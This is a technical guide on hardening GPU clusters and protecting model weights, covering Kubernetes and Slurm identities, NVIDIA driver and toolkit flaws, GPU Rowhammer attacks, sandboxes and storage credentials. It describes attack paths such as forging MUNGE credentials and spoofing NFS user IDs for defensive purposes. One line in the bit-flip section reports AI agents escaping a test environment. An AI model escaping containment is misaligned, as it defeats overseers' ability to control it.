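For pods with this setting, Kubernetes stops enforcing the Restricted rules against running as root. It still requires them to drop all capabilities, so an image that installs packages or changes file ownership at startup may fail. Such an image can run in a Baseline namespace, which permits the capabilities it usually needs.

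GPU clusters run into several limits:

- **GPUs.** In its notes for version 26.3.1 of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA says that it doesn't support user namespaces for pods that request GPUs. One of the CDI helper programs runs as the remapped user and can't read the container's configuration, so the container fails to start. The notes up to version 26.7.0 list no fix. NVIDIA has changed how its toolkit installs this helper, so newer releases are worth testing.
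- **RDMA.** Pods with user namespaces normally can't use the host's network, which many RDMA setups rely on. Kubernetes' *KEP-5607* (2025), an enhancement proposal, adds an experimental option to combine the two, but it is off by default. CAP_IPC_LOCK also stops working as a way around the locked-memory limit, because the kernel looks for it in the host's namespace.
- **Storage.** Linux's NFS client can't translate user IDs at mount time, so these pods can't mount NFS volumes. Administrators have to check other shared file systems one by one. Object storage works normally, because the job reaches it over the network without mounting anything.

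User namespaces also don't separate jobs on shared storage. The kernel translates IDs back when a pod writes to a volume, so container user 1000 creates files that belong to user 1000 on disk. Two jobs that both run as user 1000 in their containers and mount the same volume can read each other's checkpoints, even though they run as different users on the node. Each training run therefore needs its own user ID or its own volume.

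For now, a real non-root ID and the Restricted standard are a better choice for GPU jobs than user namespaces. User namespaces are more useful for work without GPUs, such as preparing data or extracting weights from a checkpoint.

With `hostUsers: false`, the kubelet and containerd still run as root on the host. A different feature, which moved to beta in Kubernetes 1.37, puts these node programs in a user namespace too, so flaws like the two above would give an attacker only an ordinary account. The Kubernetes project suggests it for production clusters and for AI coding agents that need their own test clusters. It is less suitable for the 1,000 training nodes because some network and storage plugins don't work with it. The GPU Operator's driver containers wouldn't work either, since they need real root to load modules. In *rootless usernetes gpu*, the developer vsoch easily got GPUs working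 in one such Kubernetes distribution with Docker running as root underneath, but this broke the multi-node setup.

### Starting a job on Slurm

Slurm relies on ordinary Linux accounts. A researcher normally has the same user ID on every node, and the job runs under that ID.

1. The researcher submits a script on a login node. The submission command asks MUNGE, a local authentication service, for a credential that contains the researcher's user and group IDs.
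2. Slurm's controller, slurmctld, verifies the credential and chooses the nodes. It usually runs under its own non-root account.
3. The node agent, slurmd, receives the job as root. It may first run the administrator's preparation script, also as root.
4. slurmd starts slurmstepd, a root process that supervises the job on that node. It sets resource limits and can block access to GPUs that Slurm didn't allocate to the job.
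5. slurmstepd creates a child process, which switches to the researcher's IDs and then runs the script. Root ends here for the job, while slurmstepd stays root until the job finishes.

slurmd normally runs as root because Linux lets a process switch to any user's ID only if it has CAP_SETUID. Under an ordinary account, slurmd could start jobs only for that account. The GPU restriction also needs root, and it works only if the administrator has turned on device constraints. Otherwise Slurm just sets an environment variable that lists the job's GPUs, which the job can ignore.

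MUNGE encrypts and signs each credential with a secret key that every node shares. Slurm uses the key to verify that a request from user 20017 came from that user. Anyone who has the key can forge a credential for any user, including root. An intruder with root on one of the 1,000 nodes can read the key, submit a job as the training run's user and have Slurm run it on another node, where the job can open the run's checkpoints. Slurm's newer built-in authentication also uses a shared key, so replacing MUNGE with it doesn't remove this risk.

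Kubernetes has an advantage over Slurm because each kubelet can have its own credential, which the API server can restrict to the pods on that node. The closest equivalent on Slurm is to run training and serving as separate clusters with different keys. If an intruder gets root on any node, administrators should also replace the key on all nodes.

### Rootless containers on Slurm

Slurm jobs can use containers without a program that runs as root, such as containerd. Apptainer, which is widely used on research clusters, and Enroot, NVIDIA's container tool, start the container after Slurm has switched to the researcher's account. Both can create a user namespace, which lets the researcher set up the container's file system without root on the host. They can also make the GPU driver's libraries and device files available inside the container.

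Hostile labels in an image are less dangerous here, because the program that reads them has only the researcher's permissions. But the administrator has to let ordinary users create user namespaces, which gives them access to kernel code that otherwise only root can reach. Attackers have found flaws in that code before. Apptainer can use a setuid root helper instead, but then a root program handles images that users supply, and the kernel's file system code isn't designed to withstand malicious ones. For a cluster that installs kernel updates promptly, user namespaces seem the better choice.

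Apptainer and Enroot provide much less isolation than a Restricted pod. By default, their containers share the host's network and process list, which makes RDMA simple to set up. A job inside one of these containers can do roughly what the researcher's account could do outside it, so file permissions and Slurm's device limits must provide most of the protection.

### Performance

There are few published measurements of the overhead that rootless containers add to GPU training, and neither Kubernetes announcement about user namespaces includes a benchmark. The overhead should be small once training is under way, because the kernel checks a job's permissions when the job opens a GPU or registers a buffer, but not for each calculation or RDMA transfer.

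Startup used to take longer because, in early versions of Kubernetes' user namespaces, the kubelet had to change the owner of every file in a volume before the pod could use it. At 10,000 files a second, this would take almost three hours for a dataset of 100 million files. Linux now translates the files' owner IDs when it mounts the volume, which the Kubernetes project describes as instant regardless of the volume's size.

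Ordinary network traffic can still be slow under a fully rootless runtime. The runtime can't connect a container to the host's network in the usual way, so it often passes packets through a user-level program, which is much slower than the kernel. This could slow down a job that loads weights or data over such a connection. Containers that share the host's network avoid the problem.

### A job specification

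This specification describes one training worker on Kubernetes. In practice it would be a template from which the controller creates all 1,000 pods.

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: train-worker-0
  namespace: training                  # enforces the Restricted standard
spec:
  restartPolicy: Never
  automountServiceAccountToken: false  # no API credential in the job
  securityContext:
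    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 20017                   # reserved for this training run
    runAsGroup: 20017
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: worker
    image: registry.example.com/train@sha256:<digest>  # one exact image
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    env:
    - {name: HOME, value: /tmp}        # user 20017 can write here
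    - {name: USER, value: trainer}     # some libraries look for a name
    resources:
      limits:
        nvidia.com/gpu: 8
        example.com/rdma: 1            # name depends on the plugin
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: shm, mountPath: /dev/shm}
    - {name: checkpoints, mountPath: /checkpoints}
  volumes:
  - name: shm
    emptyDir: {medium: Memory, sizeLimit: 64Gi}  # private shared memory
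  - name: checkpoints
    persistentVolumeClaim:
      claimName: run-17-checkpoints    # only this run's checkpoints
```

A serving worker needs the same security settings but should have a different user ID, namespace and image. It mounts one released model read-only instead of the checkpoint volume. It doesn't need the RDMA device, because all eight GPUs are in one node. Its container's file system can usually be read-only too, which makes it harder for an intruder to leave modified code behind. Network rules should let it receive requests only from the company's gateway. Its health check has to allow time for loading the model, since reading 1 TB at 10 GB per second takes 100 seconds.

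### What usually breaks

Images are the most common problem, because containers run as root by default in Docker and Kubernetes, as NVIDIA's *User Identity in Containers* points out. Many images install packages at startup or write to root's home directory. The best fix is to install everything during the image build and give the job's user access to the few directories it writes to. If the image identifies its user by name instead of number, the kubelet can't confirm that the user isn't root and won't start the container. Setting runAsUser solves this.

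If a container runs under a numeric ID with no matching user entry in the image, Python code that looks up the current user's name stops with an error, sometimes deep inside a training library. Setting the USER variable usually fixes this. A missing home directory can also prevent an interactive shell from starting. Run:ai can create a temporary home directory, which disappears with the container. Red Hat's OpenShift assigns random non-root IDs by default, so images for it can't depend on a particular user.

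File ownership often causes failures when a company moves an existing project away from root. Checkpoints and caches from earlier jobs belong to root, so the new job can't overwrite them. An administrator can change the files' owner once, and every job in the run should then use the same user ID. This should preferably be an ID from the company's staff directory, which Run:ai can pass to the container. Giving all researchers user ID 1000 avoids permission errors, but only because the file server then treats them as the same user.

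Locked-memory limits are harder to fix from inside a job. A Kubernetes container normally inherits its limits from containerd, so the administrator raises the limit in containerd's startup settings, which affects every container on the node. Kubernetes' *KEP-5758* proposes a limit for each container, but only pods at the Privileged level could set it, so it wouldn't help jobs in a Restricted namespace. The feature was still in alpha in March 2026, when Bing Hongtao (2026), in *[sig-node] [Exception Request] KEP-5758*, asked for more time to get it into version 1.36. Slurm copies the submitting user's limits to the job by default, so a low limit on the login node can also apply on the training nodes. The administrator can exclude locked memory from this copying.

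Debuggers can fail because some Linux distributions let them attach only to programs they started, although Linux usually lets users inspect their own processes. Researchers then ask for CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which Baseline and Restricted both forbid. They can instead start the training program under the debugger. If one job has the whole node, the administrator can also relax the distribution's rule there. For a pod that is already running, Kubernetes can add a temporary debugging container with the same user ID, and the Restricted rules apply to that container too. Anyone allowed to add such a container can read the job's memory, including the weights, so the company should grant that permission as carefully as access to the checkpoints.

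## Flaws in privileged GPU software and how to contain them

A job that runs as user 20017 without any capabilities still depends on privileged NVIDIA software. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs as root to set up the job's container, and the kernel driver handles the job's GPU requests while it runs. Researchers have found serious flaws in both. They have also shown that an ordinary program can become root by corrupting the memory of some GPUs. A non-root account does little against most of these attacks, so a company also has to limit what an attacker gains when one succeeds.

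### Flaws in the kernel driver

A program reaches the driver by opening a GPU device file and calling ioctl, a system call that carries a command and a pointer to more data. The kernel passes the call to NVIDIA's driver, which processes the program's data with full kernel privileges. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the driver allocates GPU memory, switches between programs and builds the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. A running program needs the driver less often, because it can put most of its commands in memory that the GPU reads directly. But a hostile program can still send the driver malformed requests.

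NVIDIA publishes bulletins on driver flaws several times a year and scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In April 2025 it disclosed CVE-2025-23244 (7.8), which could let an unprivileged Linux user gain higher permissions. In October 2025 it disclosed CVE-2025-23280 (7.0), an error that made the Linux driver keep using memory it had already released. NVIDIA fixed both in new driver versions. Running the job as non-root would not have protected against either flaw, because an attacker needed only an ordinary account with access to the GPU.

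GPUBreach exposed another weakness in the driver, which didn't check the contents of some of the messages that the GPU writes into the server's main memory before trusting them. An attacker who already controls the GPU can use this to change kernel memory and become root. Lin and colleagues confirmed the problem in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and recommend that the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted. Because the attack starts from an ordinary account, running the job without root wouldn't have prevented it either.

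Fixing the driver is disruptive on the example training cluster, because a node can't be running any jobs during an upgrade and one run occupies all 1,000 nodes. The company can stop the run at a checkpoint, or replace a few nodes at a time if it has spares. Either option gives the company a reason to postpone the upgrade, and postponing it leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

### Flaws in the Container Toolkit

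The Container Toolkit does most of its work on the host before the job's code starts, using an image that may come from an attacker. Between September 2024 and July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed three serious flaws in the toolkit that could let an attacker use a malicious image to escape the container and reach the host.

| | CVE-2024-0132 | CVE-2025-23359 | CVE-2025-23266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Race condition | Race condition | Code execution in a setup program |
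| Severity | 9.0 or 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| Toolkit versions affected | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 1.17.3 | Up to 1.17.7 |
| Fixed in Toolkit | 1.16.2 | 1.17.4 | 1.17.8 |
| Fixed in GPU Operator | 24.6.2 | 24.9.2 | 25.3.1 |
| Affects CDI | No | No | Yes |
| Would a non-root job have helped? | Partly | Partly | No |

In both race conditions, the toolkit checked something and then used it a moment later, which gave an attacker time to change it. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024) warns that CVE-2024-0132 could give an attacker complete control of the host, and scores it 9.0. OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) scores it 8.3, rating the attack as harder to carry out but requiring no privileges. NVIDIA's first patch apparently didn't fix the vulnerability. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* links to news reports about an incomplete patch and a new exploit that bypasses it, and according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359*,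 a proof of concept existed by April 2025.

A non-root user ID would probably have reduced the damage from these two flaws. They exposed the host's file system to the container, but ordinary file permissions would still have applied to a process running as user 20017. That process couldn't have opened containerd's control socket or files reserved for root. It could have read anything open to all users and files that belonged to the same user ID, which is another reason not to run every researcher's jobs as user 1000.

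CVE-2025-23266 was worse in this respect because the job's user ID made no difference. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* places the flaw in hooks, which are small programs that run while a container starts. The attacker's code ran with the hook's permissions, before the job switched to its own user ID. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found the flaw and that it gave full root access to the host.

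Neither race condition affected administrators who used CDI, the newer way of inserting GPUs into containers. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) confirms this for the second. But GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* indicates that toolkit versions before 1.17.5 had the hook flaw only in CDI mode, so an administrator who had switched to CDI to avoid the earlier flaws could have become vulnerable to this one. CDI is still the better default, but the toolkit still needs updates.

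Toolkit updates are fairly easy to install because the toolkit runs while a container is starting, so jobs already running can usually continue. All three attacks also required a malicious image. If the control plane accepts only images signed by the company's build pipeline, an outsider or a careless researcher can't simply bring one in, but someone who controls the pipeline still can.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

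Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips. Memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells packed so closely that rapidly reading one row can drain charge from neighboring rows and flip their bits. Researchers have known about this in ordinary server memory for more than a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do it on a separate graphics card. They flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, but none on an A100 or a laptop's RTX 3080.

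The researchers flipped only eight bits, but flipping a single bit in the right part of one weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to almost zero. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the researchers had turned off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair errors.

GPUBreach used bit flips on the same type of card to corrupt the attacker's own page tables, which gave an unprivileged program access to all of the GPU's memory. The researchers used this access to read a language model's weights, then exploited the driver's trust in GPU messages to become root on the host. ECC was off. The IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the server's main memory a device can reach, was on, but it didn't stop the attack because it allowed the GPU to write to the driver's message buffers.

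Two other 2026 attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only if the IOMMU is off. heise online's *GPUBreach* says that GDDRHammer doesn't produce a root shell. Andrew Kwong, one of the researchers behind GDDRHammer, claims "complete compromise of the machine" in a statement quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. This disagreement matters little for the safety of weights, since Kwong's team could read and write all of the CPU's memory.

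ECC corrects one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two, but three can look like a different, correctable error, which the hardware then "corrects" to the wrong value. Earlier attacks produced too few flips for this to matter, so ECC seemed an adequate defense until August 2026. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) with ECC off, compared with 758 for the best earlier GPU attack.

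The researchers then turned ECC on and attacked an A6000. Roughly once an hour they caused an error that ECC detected but couldn't correct, which crashed every program on the GPU. They also got root on the host in two ways. One used these detected errors and worked only with the IOMMU off. The other worked with the IOMMU on, but it needed a triple flip that ECC didn't detect, and the researchers found only one of those. The A6000 is the only card on which the paper demonstrates gaining root with ECC on, because the other three were rented cloud GPUs on which the researchers couldn't enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports that the attack gained root on all four cards with ECC on.

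NVIDIA currently advises using ECC and the IOMMU together and monitoring memory errors. OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarizes this advice and adds that a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem. The advice is sound, even though the A6000 result shows that the combination can fail. With both protections on, the attacker needed a rare kind of error and spent about four days looking for suitable memory locations, and that much hammering should show up in the GPU's error counts. On GDDR6 cards, however, ECC takes up 6.25 percent of the memory and can slow programs by as much as 10 percent.

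The example's serving GPUs each hold 125 GB of weights, so they would have to be data-center models with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). None of these papers reports bit flips on such a GPU. GPUThor's patterns failed on an A30, which has HBM2, and on several newer GDDR6 cards. That is reassuring, but earlier tests with special equipment did flip bits in HBM2 chips. Data-center GPUs also handle detected errors better. An A100 or H100 limits the effect of an uncorrectable error to the affected application, so a hostile job is less likely to crash other jobs.

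The immediate risk is on workstations and small development clusters with the four vulnerable cards, especially because the GPUThor researchers plan to release their code on November 15. A company should keep credentials for the weight store off any of those machines that run untrusted code. On a cluster of data-center GPUs, software flaws deserve more attention. The Next Web points out that the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 didn't need a hardware flaw to do so.

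### Filters, gVisor and virtual machines

Patches help only with known flaws. To limit the damage from unknown ones, an operator can put a barrier between the job and the host. Three common options differ mainly in whether the GPU driver runs on the host's side of the barrier.

| | System-call filter | gVisor | Virtual machine with its own GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the driver runs | Host kernel | Host kernel | Guest kernel |
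| What a driver flaw gives an attacker | Root on the node | Root on the node, if gVisor forwards the faulty command | Root in the job's virtual machine |
| What the job loses | Almost nothing | Usually RDMA, some GPU functions and the newest drivers | Usually live migration; direct RDMA to GPU memory needs extra setup |
| Measured overhead | Small for each system call | System calls 2.2 times slower (2019, without GPUs) | 0 to 2 percent (2014, KVM) |

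**System-call filtering.** Seccomp, which the Restricted standard requires, can do little to protect the GPU driver, because a GPU job has to use ioctl. A filter can check the call's number and direct arguments, but it can't follow a pointer into the job's memory, where many of the driver's detailed commands are, so it has to allow harmless and dangerous commands alike. Seccomp is still worth using, since it adds very little overhead and doesn't interfere with GPUs or RDMA.

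**gVisor**, Google's open-source sandbox, handles most of a job's system calls in an ordinary process instead of the host's kernel. It has no GPU driver, so its nvproxy component forwards GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host. Unlike a seccomp filter, nvproxy copies and reads the detailed command in each request and forwards only commands on its list, which puts parts of the driver out of the job's reach. A flaw in a permitted command still leads to root on the node, which is why gVisor's documentation tells users to keep the NVIDIA driver up to date.

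gVisor also depends on details of the driver that change between versions, so it supports only particular versions, and an administrator may have to wait before installing a fix. Its GPU support has focused on computing within one node, with little support for RDMA, which makes it a poor choice for the 1,000-node training run. It also doesn't contain flaws in NVIDIA's setup programs if those run on the host before the sandbox starts.

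*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that gVisor made system calls 2.2 times slower and opening files 216 times slower. Google has since rewritten much of the code involved, so these figures probably overstate the slowdown now. GPU calculations don't pass through gVisor. The overhead matters more for a job that reads millions of small files than for one that loads a model once and then answers requests.

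**Virtual machines.** With GPU passthrough, the host hands a whole GPU to a virtual machine (the guest). The guest's kernel runs NVIDIA's driver, so the host doesn't need to load it. The IOMMU, which must be on, restricts the GPU to the guest's memory. A driver flaw then gives the attacker root in the guest rather than on the host. The same applies to flaws in the Container Toolkit if the container is also set up inside the guest, as it is with Kata Containers, which gives each Kubernetes pod its own virtual machine.

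Passthrough can keep nearly all of the GPU's features. In the example, the host would give the guest all eight GPUs and access to the NVLink switches between them. RDMA takes more work to set up. The host can give the guest a network card or a virtual function (part of the card that behaves like a separate device), but the IOMMU may route transfers between the card and a GPU through the processor, which slows them. Administrators can avoid this by configuring the card and the server's internal switches to allow direct transfers. The guest also takes longer to start because the host must first reserve and pin all of the guest's memory.

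*GPU Passthrough Performance* (Walters et al., 2014) compared several hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. With KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, GPU programs reached 98 to 100 percent of their normal speed. The GPUs it tested are now very old, and it didn't test thousands of GPUs exchanging data by RDMA, so a developer should measure its own workload. Even a 2 percent loss would be like losing 160 of the training cluster's 8,000 GPUs.

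### Root inside the guest

Moving root from the host into a virtual machine protects everything else on the node, including the host's logs, the node agent's credentials and the memory of other guests. This keeps a flaw in one job from giving an attacker control of the machine, and perhaps of the cluster. It doesn't protect the weights inside a serving guest, where an attacker with root can read the whole terabyte, but hostile code in the serving job could already do that as an ordinary user.

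A virtual machine confines a driver flaw only if the job runs inside the guest and the node agent runs outside it. Many cloud providers rent out GPU nodes that are virtual machines, and customers run the kubelet, containerd and all their jobs inside one guest. A driver flaw there gives an attacker the kubelet's credential, just as it would on a physical server. The guest protects the cloud provider from its customer, but not the customer's cluster from a job. Slurm has the same problem if slurmd runs in the guest, because root there can read the cluster's shared authentication key.

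Some components also remain shared:

- **The GPU and its firmware.** Root in the guest has much more direct access to the GPU than an ordinary job does, including to the small processor on the card that runs NVIDIA's firmware. A flaw in that firmware could let an attacker leave something behind for the next job. The operator should reset the GPUs between jobs and check their firmware before reuse.
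- **The hypervisor.** Hypervisors have flaws too, and one that lets a guest escape gives the attacker the host. But a hypervisor that does little more than hand over whole devices can expose a much smaller interface than the GPU driver does.
- **The network.** An advisory from July 2025 by the UAE Cyber Security Council lists CVE-2025-23263 in DOCA-Host and Mellanox OFED, the host software for NVIDIA's network cards. The flaw could let an attacker in a virtual machine gain privileges on the network segment it used. Other network software runs outside the nodes altogether. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in Unified Fabric Manager, which manages a cluster's InfiniBand network. A sandbox around a job can't contain a flaw in a service that runs somewhere else.

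Memory attacks also work inside virtual machines, and GPUThor produced some of its bit flips on rented cloud machines. If a guest has the GPU to itself, however, it can attack only its own driver, so a version of GPUBreach should gain root only within that guest. Sharing one GPU between guests is riskier, because a flip might affect another guest's data.

An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the job, but the host's administrator can still read the job's memory unless the hardware encrypts it.

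The serving nodes are the best place for the example company to start using virtual machines. They process text from strangers, so running each job in its own virtual machine would contain a lot of risk. It would also add little overhead, because each job uses all eight GPUs and doesn't need RDMA. Experiments with unreviewed code, including code that AI agents write, should also run in virtual machines, preferably on nodes that have no access to the weight store. The case is weaker for the main training run, which uses reviewed code and whole nodes and would account for most of the lost performance and RDMA setup work. For that run, the company could reasonably rely on signed images, the Restricted standard and prompt patches, as long as it is willing to interrupt the run to fix a serious driver flaw.

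## Permissions and keys for stored model weights

A non-root account or a virtual machine limits what hostile code can do to a node, but not what a job can read from the weight store. The store needs its own permissions, with a different identity for each step between the training job and the serving node.

### From checkpoint to released model

Suppose training run 17, which uses user ID 20017, saves a checkpoint every hour. Each node writes its share of the checkpoint to the run's folder. An evaluation job loads some of the checkpoints to measure the model's progress. When the company approves one for release, the checkpoint promoter copies its weights to a folder for released models, where a serving job can read them. A cleanup job deletes old checkpoints, and a storage administrator sets the rules that all of these programs follow.

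| Identity | Write | Read | List | Promote | Delete | Change policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | New files in its run's folder | Its run's latest checkpoint, when restarting | Its run's folder | No | No | No |
| Evaluation job | Test results only | One checkpoint | No | No | No | No |
| Checkpoint promoter | One new released model | One approved checkpoint | That checkpoint's files | Yes | No | No |
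| Serving job | No | One released model | That model's files | No | No | No |
| Cleanup job | No | No | All checkpoints | No | Old checkpoints | No |
| Storage administrator | No | No | Everything | No | No | Yes |

Storage administrators can change the policy, so they can grant themselves every other permission in the table. A "no" in their row means only that they would have to change the policy first, which the logs should record.

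Write permission can also let a job destroy checkpoints it has no permission to delete, because writing to an existing name in object storage normally replaces the old file. The company should set the store to keep old versions or refuse to overwrite files. On an ordinary file system, a job that can create files in a folder can usually delete its own files there too, so the table is easier to enforce with object storage.

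Most stores have no built-in "promote" permission. Promoting a model requires permission to read from one folder and write to another, and the company should give that combination only to a small program, the promoter, that doesn't run researchers' code. A compromised training job could still take over the promoter through a checkpoint, because some PyTorch checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. A format that stores only numbers and their labels avoids this. RAND recommends checking weights with hashes and digital signatures. In the example, the promoter would sign each released model, and the serving job would check the signature before loading it.

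### Writing checkpoints without reading old models

A training job has to save its progress, but it rarely needs to read last year's models. It runs for months with code from many researchers and outside libraries, and its credential is on all 1,000 nodes. If that credential can read the entire store, one tampered library can expose every model the company has kept. Limiting the credential to writing in the run's folder prevents this, although hostile code can still steal the model in training, which the job already has in memory.

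Restarts make it hard to withhold read access completely. If each node fails once every 1,000 days on average, a run on 1,000 nodes loses one about once a day. The job stops, and the nodes usually have to load the last checkpoint to continue. That load has to work at night without anyone approving it.

The simplest solution is to let the job read its own run's folder at all times. A stricter one is to give the job, at each restart, a read credential that covers only the latest checkpoint and expires soon afterwards. If the store can deliver 10 GB per second, loading 7 TB takes 700 seconds, so a credential that lasts half an hour is enough. The stricter method protects older checkpoints, but hostile code inside the job could crash the job on purpose and wait for the next read credential. Since the latest checkpoint is usually the most valuable one in the folder, the simple rule is probably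 good enough for most companies.

A new run that starts from an existing model needs one more exception. The job launcher can grant the run permission to read that one model during its first startup, then withdraw the permission.

### Short-lived credentials

The store can apply these rules only if a job can prove which run it belongs to. Companies used to put a permanent key in the job's settings, and such keys tend to end up in logs, container images and backups. Kubernetes and the large cloud providers now let a job exchange a signed identity token for a temporary storage credential. On AWS, the exchange has six steps:

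1. The kubelet asks the API server for a token for the pod. According to Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), a kubelet may do this only for pods on its own node.
2. The API server creates the token and signs it with a private key. The token contains the job's service account, its pod and node, the cluster that issued it, the service that should accept it (the audience) and an expiry time. By default it lasts an hour, and the minimum is ten minutes.
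3. The kubelet puts the token in a file inside the container. The job sends it to AWS's credential service and names the role (a set of permissions) that it wants. It doesn't need any earlier AWS credential for this, as AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains.
4. The credential service checks the signature, the audience, the expiry time and whether the role accepts this service account. It then returns a temporary credential, which lasts an hour by default. The job can request anything from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which an administrator can set as high as 12 hours.
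5. The job signs its storage requests with this credential, and the store checks each request against the role's permissions.
6. After 80 percent of the token's lifetime, or 48 minutes for a one-hour token, the kubelet starts trying to replace it. The job has to read the new token and repeat the exchange before its storage credential expires.

The job specification given earlier turns off Kubernetes' automatic token, which is meant for the API server. If the job uses object storage, the specification needs these additional lines:

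```yaml
spec:
  serviceAccountName: run-17
  containers:
  - name: worker
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: identity, mountPath: /var/run/identity, readOnly: true}
  volumes:
  - name: identity
    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          audience: storage-credentials  # the name the service expects
          expirationSeconds: 3600
          path: token
```

A token's audience limits which services will accept it. Kubernetes' older tokens had no audience, so any service that received a job's token could use it to impersonate the job to other services. The API server rejects a token whose only audience is the storage credential service, so someone who steals it can't use it to start pods.

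The company can limit each job's access by creating a role for each run, but these roles add up over the years. AWS can instead tag a job's credentials with its cluster, namespace and service account, so that a single role can limit each job to the folder that matches its tags. A job can also send a session policy when it requests credentials, and AWS then grants only the permissions that both the role and the policy allow. Hostile code that makes the request itself can leave out the policy, so the half-hour credential for restarts should come from a service that the job doesn't control.

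**Expiry.** A thief who steals a new one-hour token can exchange it just before it expires for a storage credential that lasts another hour. That gives almost two hours of access, or almost 13 if the role allows 12-hour credentials. Even AWS's shortest credential, at 15 minutes, lasts long enough to copy the whole model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Limits on outbound traffic are a better defense against fast copying. Expiry mainly protects against someone who finds an old credential in a log or disk image.

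Some clusters extend a service account token's lifetime without making it obvious. Red Hat's *Using bound service account tokens* warns that OpenShift replaces the requested lifetime with one year, and that administrators can't change this. Kubernetes' design document describes a similar extension that applies only to requests for one particular duration, to help older software that doesn't reload its token. An administrator should check the expiry time in an issued token instead of relying on the setting.

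**Revocation.** Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that the API server keeps no central record of the tokens it has issued, so an administrator can't revoke just one. Deleting the pod makes the API server reject its tokens, but an outside service that checks only the signature and the expiry time will keep accepting them until they expire. The storage credential the job already received also remains valid. After a theft, the administrator therefore has to delete the pod and block the role or its current sessions at the store.

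An intruder with root on a node can read the token files of every pod on it, and can use the kubelet's own credential to request new tokens for those pods. All 1,000 training nodes run pods for run 17, so an intruder with root on any one of them can read the run's checkpoints. The intruder can't read the released models from there if those require a different service account and the serving pods run on other nodes. Anyone allowed to start pods under run 17's service account can also read the run's checkpoints, even without root.

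### Encryption keys and their administrators

Permissions don't protect weights from someone who removes a disk, or from an administrator who changes the permissions. RAND's list of controls includes encrypting weights both in storage and in transit. Large stores usually encrypt stored files with envelope encryption, which uses one key for the data and another to protect that key:

1. Before saving a checkpoint, the job asks a key service for a new data key, which is typically a random number of 32 bytes.
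2. The key service returns the data key in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under a master key. The master key never leaves the service.
3. The job encrypts the checkpoint with the readable data key, saves the encrypted data key next to it, and erases the readable one from memory.
4. To open the checkpoint later, the promoter sends the encrypted data key to the key service. If the promoter has permission to use the master key, the service decrypts the data key and returns it.

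Since the master key encrypts only data keys, the company can replace it by re-encrypting a few dozen bytes for each checkpoint instead of 7 TB. If each model has its own master key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the model unreadable, including forgotten backups. The key service also keeps its own log of who opened which checkpoint.

A key service can also enforce write-only access by letting a job create data keys but not decrypt old ones. However, when Amazon's S3 does the encryption with a key from AWS's key service, a job needs decrypt permission to upload a file in several parts, as it normally would for a node's 7 GB share. Encrypting the data inside the job avoids this requirement.

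The storage administrator and the key administrator should be different people. The storage administrator can change the store's rules and copy any file, but the copies are encrypted. The key administrator can let anyone use the master key, but can't get the files. To read a checkpoint, they would have to work together. If one person has both jobs, they can read a checkpoint by changing two settings instead of one, so the encryption adds very little protection. The same is true of anyone who can appoint people to both jobs, such as the owner of the company's cloud account. Changes made from that account should require a second person's approval.

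If the store's own software encrypts the weights, an administrator who can modify that software could save an unencrypted copy. Encrypting the weights inside the training job avoids this but makes the job's code more complicated. RAND also recommends hardware-based encryption. Self-encrypting drives, one form of this, protect against little besides theft of the drive, because an unlocked drive returns readable data to any program on the server.

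Under this division of work, the key administrator can't read the weights but can make them permanently unreadable by deleting the master key. Key services usually impose a waiting period before a deletion takes effect, and the company should set an alert for deletion requests.

Encryption in storage does not protect model weights once a job has loaded them, because root on that node can read both the weights and the data key from memory. A key service that releases keys only to attested machines can at least withhold them from nodes running unapproved software.

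### User IDs on shared file systems

Many clusters keep checkpoints on a shared file system because the nodes can write to it in parallel and most training software expects ordinary files. The node mounts the file system, so the job usually doesn't exchange any tokens, and a numeric user ID may be all that identifies the job.

NFS (Network File System) is a standard way for Linux machines to share files. Under its traditional security method, AUTH_SYS, the client sends a user ID and group IDs with each request. The server compares them with the file's permissions but cannot check that the user ID is genuine. *exports(5)*, the Linux manual page for configuring an NFS server, lists AUTH_SYS as the default and describes it as having no cryptographic security.

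Suppose an intruder has root on a development node that mounts the same file system as the training cluster. The intruder starts a process as user 20017 and opens a checkpoint. The node's kernel sends the number 20017 to the server, and the server returns the file. The intruder doesn't need a password, a token or a flaw in the server. By default, the server requires requests to come from a network port below 1024, which ordinary users normally can't use. This prevents them from sending forged requests with their own programs, but it doesn't stop an intruder with root, who can use those ports.

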